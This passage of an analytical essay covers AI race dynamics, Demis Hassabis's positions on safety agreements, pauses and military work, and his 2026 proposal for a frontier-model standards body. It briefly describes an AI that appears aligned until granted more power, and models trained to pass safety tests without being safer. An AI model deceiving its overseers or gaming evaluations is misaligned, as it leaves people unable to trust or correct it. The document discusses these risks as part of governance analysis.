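| Skip | Skip | 0.46 | 0.67 |

At 0.3, A and B each do better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and get 0.46, instead of the 0.62 they would have got if both had tested. The chance of disaster rises from 5% to 30%. A promise to test would not be enough, because each would gain by breaking it.

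At 0.9, A does best to test if it expects B to test. If it expects B to skip, skipping is slightly better (0.665 against 0.662). An agreement can then hold without any penalty if each laboratory trusts the other to keep it. The change comes at about 0.41, so the rivals don't have to be on close terms.

There are two other solutions. Bostrom's is for one laboratory to be so far ahead that it will win even after testing. It then gets 0.95 by testing and 0.70 by skipping, so it tests. The other is to punish laboratories that skip testing. At 0.3, a penalty slightly above 0.04 is enough if the rival tests, and one slightly above 0.17 is enough whatever the rival does. These figures assume that skipping is always detected. If inspectors catch only half of the cases, the penalties have to be twice as large.

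### What a three-year agreement would need

Hassabis wanted the most capable developers to agree, but a three-year wait would give less capable ones time to catch up. The agreement would have to include everyone less than about three years behind, or stop them some other way. Bostrom's slowdown of a few months is easier in this respect, since a single leader might have a lead that long.

It can be hard to tell how far behind a rival is. DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui until 27 January 2016, months after the match. According to Metz, LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said two weeks before the announcement that such a machine was unlikely to exist.

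Developers would also have to agree on when the three years began. Kurzweil told the panel that people dismiss each advance as not really AI, and that they would do the same when AGI arrived. He said AGI would have been around for a few years by the time the controversy settled. The uneven progress Selman described makes the starting point even harder to define, because a system might be far better than people at programming and worse at much else. Developers would need to choose particular abilities in advance and test for them, which is more practical than waiting for everyone to recognise AGI.

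Three years may be the wrong length too. Harris said that people find it consoling to think superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, but that this assumes they know how long it takes to build it safely. A three-year verification period makes a similar assumption, and Hassabis gave no reason for his figure, at least in the partial transcript. Verification might also fail. Slate Star Codex described the worry that an AI could appear to follow human values until people gave it more power, while nobody could look inside and see what it was "really thinking". Watching such a system's behaviour for three more years would not help much, and researchers would need better ways to examine how it worked.

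The proposal still has merit. Even a shorter agreement, with tests that caught only some failures, would be better than both laboratories skipping the tests. But they would have to agree before the race became close, as Hassabis seems to have recognised. In 2018 he told Metz that people should use the time "when things are calm" to prepare.

### Governments and regulators

One panelist wanted regulators to oversee AI as they oversee cars, aircraft, drugs and food. The partial transcript does not name him, but he was almost certainly Musk, because he said he dealt with car and aircraft regulators all the time. He called regulators "a bit of a buzz kill" but thought they were necessary for anything that put the public at risk.

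Musk developed the idea that July in a speech to the National Governors Association. Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2017), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, emphasised that his regulator would first find out what AI developers were doing and only then make rules. International Business Times' *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'* quotes him as wanting it to tell companies, "you all need to just pause and make sure this is safe". A regulator with this power could solve the problem in the invented example, because neither laboratory would have to trust the other.

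Some AI researchers objected that regulation would be misguided, or would stifle innovation and help companies overseas. The objection about overseas companies is a version of Hassabis's third premise. A national regulator can hold back every company in its own country, but its government may not want it to if foreign companies carry on. Slate Star Codex drew the same distinction, with regulation as the answer within a country and cooperation between countries. The attendees, who were mostly American and European, realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers, so they were poorly placed to start the global agreement they were discussing.

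Hassabis was right that this is the hardest part. Companies in one country share courts and a government that can punish them for breaking an agreement, while governments have no comparable authority above them. In 2026, geopolitical competition was still preventing a coordinated slowdown, according to *The Day After AGI*, Digital Watch's account of Hassabis's discussion with Amodei at Davos that year.

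### How many AIs and whose goals

The panellists disagreed about the question Hassabis wanted people to think about more. Bostrom suggested that the need for a single leader might be an argument for a society where AI is restricted and unified. Musk wanted the opposite. He said the world was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, and that a good future required AI that anyone could have and a fast connection between brains and computers. He warned that if only a small group had AI, they could become dictators, and he quoted the nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton on freedom as the distribution of power.

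An audience member from MIT then asked whether AI tends towards "winner take all", with whoever is ahead pulling further ahead. If it does, giving everyone access at the start would not keep power spread out for long. The partial transcript gives the questioner's name as Eric Rinolson, but he was probably the economist Erik Brynjolfsson.

In the race model, merging teams usually lowers the risk of an accident, and a small group of developers can reach an agreement more easily than a large one. But this creates another safety problem, because the same group would control the most powerful technology in the world and would set the AIs' goals unless somebody else had a say.

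Kurzweil asked the panel to imagine that technologists had built the safest AI possible but the political system had become totalitarian. The race model has no separate category for this outcome, which counts as a success if the AI works, and a rival's fear of it appears only as enmity. Yet a laboratory that expects a rival's government to use a safe AI for oppression has good reason to value the rival's win at 0.3 instead of 0.9, and at 0.3 each laboratory in the example skips its tests.

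## What Hassabis later did about races, pauses and weapons

### DeepMind's talks with Google

Hassabis told the superintelligence panel that people had not thought enough about who should set the goals of advanced AI. At the time, he and his co-founders were already negotiating with Google over who would control DeepMind's AI. Those talks began in 2015 and lasted about six years.

When the founders sold DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military or weapons purposes, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). An independent ethics board was reportedly another condition of the sale, but it met only once, informally, in 2015 and then lapsed.

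DeepMind's founders later asked for a separate legal structure. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that one of their ideas was a structure normally used by non-profit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks that year. Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

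The founders' reasoning resembles the common good principle, which says superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one organisation. When Hassabis signed that principle in 2017, he was trying to get his employer to agree to something similar.

Google had most of the leverage. It owned DeepMind and paid for its research, and as Perrigo points out, AGI will take computing power that only a few technology giants have. The founders could have resigned, but they would have needed someone else to pay for the same work.

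Hassabis later changed his mind about the whole approach. In Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him, he says that "safety isn't about governance structures". He calls the talks a "trustless negotiation" and says the energy would have been better spent on "creating real trust".

OpenAI provides some evidence for this view. Its non-profit board had formal control when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days because most of the staff sided with him. Still, trust is a weak safeguard when one side has a strong reason to break it. Hassabis had made that point about rival developers at Asilomar, and a parent company trying to keep up with its rivals faces much the same temptation. A legal agreement would at least have given DeepMind terms it could enforce.

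### The 2023 pause letter and the Davos remark

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop work on advanced AI systems for at least six months (Mollman, 2023). Musk and Bengio signed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to the idea, and Hassabis refused to sign.

He gave Mallaby several reasons:

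- Only the people who signed would have stopped, and a pause needs the whole world to take part, including China.
- Nobody had said who would monitor it.
- A pause could make the race worse. If developers stopped for ten years while chips and data centres kept improving, a lone programmer might end up with the computing power of a whole data centre.
- In 2023 there were only a few leading developers, and they all knew each other. After a long pause, the world would depend on "random actors".

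The signatories had partly addressed this by calling for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. They did not explain how anyone would get China to join or check that it had, so his first two objections still apply.

His argument about chips is weaker, because it concerns a ten-year pause and the letter was about a six-month one. If the computing power that a given sum can buy doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years but only by about 19% in six months, which would hardly bring in many new competitors. Over the three years of verification that Hassabis had suggested in 2017, it would grow almost threefold.

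The two positions are still compatible. At Asilomar he was describing an agreement among the most capable developers to check their systems at the end of the race, and in 2023 he thought AGI was still some years away. He could reasonably have wanted to save a slowdown for when it mattered most. But he had also said that agreement would be hard to reach, and by refusing to sign he passed up a chance to state what terms he would have accepted.

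Two months later he did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He told Mallaby that he had thought "long and hard" about it and would have liked a second sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. The statement didn't commit him to any particular action, which made it much easier to sign than the pause letter.

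Hassabis was still worried about races in February 2025, when he told Axios (2025) at the AI Action Summit in Paris that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more its development turns into a race. He said that rules work only when most nations agree to them and that the record on climate change "doesn't bode well".

At Davos in January 2026, he said he could support a pause if every company and country joined. This was more favorable to a pause than anything he had said about the letter, and it suggests that his objection was to a partial pause. But any company or government could prevent such a pause by refusing to join. The condition was also stricter than the "most nations" he had mentioned in Paris, and he expected little cooperation even from them.

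### Weapons and the Pentagon contract

The Asilomar principle on weapons committed Hassabis only to the view that the world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He went much further in 2018, when he and DeepMind signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

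Google adopted its own restrictions in the same year. It abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, after about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had revised these principles. The revision removed both exclusions, as Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, recounts in Transformer, an AI news site.

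Perrigo asked Hassabis later that year whether he had compromised on military work to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that companies needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and it was no longer clear that democratic values would win. He also said that openly available models, which anyone could use for anything, had become nearly as good as the best private ones. He wanted DeepMind to concentrate on work it was unusually good at, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and considered helping there a moral duty.

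He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He meant that Google still had to respect international law and human rights, and that the benefits of its work still had to substantially outweigh the harms. That may be accurate about the general test, but it is wrong about the published text, because Google had removed two explicit prohibitions. A company that weighs benefits against harms can reach a new answer whenever circumstances change, which a prohibition would prevent, and Hassabis was arguing that circumstances had changed.

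In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified military networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported that critics said the deal had few enforceable limits and could lead to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. DeepMind workers in Britain responded by trying to form a union. Staff also signed a letter urging Google to reject all classified work. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, said the company had encouraged worried employees to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad".

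Turner resigned over the deal after trying to stop it, and he describes his attempts in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He drafted a counter-offer that Google could have made to the Pentagon, and experts in military and surveillance law praised it. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition to Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist. As a last attempt, he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. They had done nothing with it by the time Google signed the contract. Turner says the contract had no restrictions on "killer robots" or mass surveillance by AI and was even weaker than OpenAI's.

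In a shorter post under the name turntrout, Turner argued that the only honest options for signatories of the 2018 pledge were to explain themselves, renounce the pledge or quit. He accused Hassabis of denying that anything had changed, and quoted the remark about principles. But Hassabis made that remark about a year before the Pentagon deal. Turner can fairly criticise it as a comment on the 2025 revision, but Hassabis was not answering Turner or defending the contract.

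DeepMind is part of Google and built the Gemini models, and it is hard to supply them without a restriction on autonomous weapons and still claim not to support the use of such weapons. Hassabis could argue that he and DeepMind had signed the pledge and Google had not, and that the contract does not prove that anyone has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon, but neither point helps him much. The Asilomar principle is easier to reconcile with the deal than the pledge is, mainly because it requires little.

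The contract also tested his preference for trust over governance structures, and the machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch called it the "litmus test". It is unclear whether Hassabis opposed the deal in private. If he did, trust did not give him enough influence to stop it. If he did not, the employees who relied on him to honour the pledge had no other protection.

### The proposed standards body

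In May 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade. According to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026), he argued for more international coordination on regulation within five to ten years. That timetable would be late, since he expected AGI in about 2030.

Hassabis (2026) expressed more urgency in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July. He wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away", that developers were in an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body for the most advanced models, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates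 American brokers under federal supervision.

The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model that meets the thresholds counts as frontier-class, and its developer as a frontier lab.
2. Frontier labs share each new model with the body for up to 30 days before release. At first they do so voluntarily.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get around safety measures.
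4. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US market.
5. If serious weaknesses come to light after release, the lab works with the body to fix them.

The body would revise its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. Labs would initially help design them, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. The rules could cover models from any country, including openly available ones, but less advanced models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

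Industry would provide most of the money so the body could afford good technical staff and enough computing power. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials. He called recent events "a bit of a wake-up call". In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company had to negotiate their release with no established procedure.

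If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs. Semafor described this as "potentially, a mandated pause". That goes further than the essay, in which Hassabis does not say whether labs could refuse, who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what test result would lead to one.

The plan would create an institution for the agreed safety procedures Hassabis argued for in 2017. After a voluntary stage, a lab that skipped the tests would lose access to the American market, so careful labs would no longer have to rely on their rivals' goodwill. The plan allows at most 30 days for checking, down from the three years he suggested at Asilomar. A month may be enough to measure known dangers, but it is very little time to look for rare or hidden failures in a system close to AGI.

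### Responses to the essay

Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the essay for its support of independent testing, the least disputed part of the plan. He said everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards, and he called it "excellent" that Hassabis had laid out a way to do so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, was glad that Hassabis had acknowledged the race but disappointed that he had "no plan" for what to do once tests showed that a model was dangerous. This is slightly unfair, because a model that failed the tests would eventually be barred from the US market, though that does not settle what happens to the model itself or whether its developer may build a stronger one. Soares also complained that Hassabis had mentioned disagreement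 among experts without describing it. According to Soares, they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%.

Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, agreed that the risks called for urgent action but rejected a self-regulatory organisation. He wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence instead of giving the industry regulatory power. Hassabis had proposed federal oversight and independent experts on the board, which partly addresses the worry about self-regulation. Leahy's main objection remains, because Hassabis wants to build AGI safely and Leahy wants to stop developers from going beyond it.

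Aaron Scher, another critic, called the plan "far too little too late". He doubted that the body could enact, verify or enforce a slowdown, and he wanted a long-term international treaty. He also pointed out that much of the risk comes from models that developers use internally, while Hassabis's review takes place before public release. A lab could keep a powerful model private and use it to build the next one without undergoing review.

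This objection is the most damaging, partly because Hassabis names self-improving systems in the essay as a coming danger. The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement applies to such systems whether or not developers release them. On this point, the framework he proposed in 2026 covers less than the principle he signed in 2017.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that other critics feared regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process. The exemption for less advanced models would protect most small developers, but not a start-up whose model had just reached the frontier.

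Three weeks after the essay, Hassabis handed the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he said he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) noted that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late at the time and that several employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the Pentagon deal. The new role gives him more freedom to campaign for the framework but less direct control over whether Google DeepMind slows down.

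### Support for a slowdown in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must deliberately slow their work on the most advanced models. Musk and Altman agreed with him within hours. Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Hassabis had now endorsed a plan that could begin with a partial slowdown, a real change from 2023, when he had objected that a pause was no use without China. He did not say how long the slowdown should last. Amodei wanted China to take part but was prepared to start without it. He argued that democracies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, who would otherwise overtake them. Bostrom had made a similar argument at Asilomar about a single leading developer.

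Amodei also proposed that independent evaluators work inside the laboratories, with access like an employee's. They could examine models before anyone decided to release them, which would partly meet Scher's objection. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to this, but mentioned no such commitment from Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each company should make sure its own models were safe. His refusal alone would prevent the universal pause that Hassabis had described at Davos.

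Huamani reported that, days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be.

On 1 December 2026 Hassabis backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for countries to manage AI risks together. He described regulation and governance as "very important", according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).
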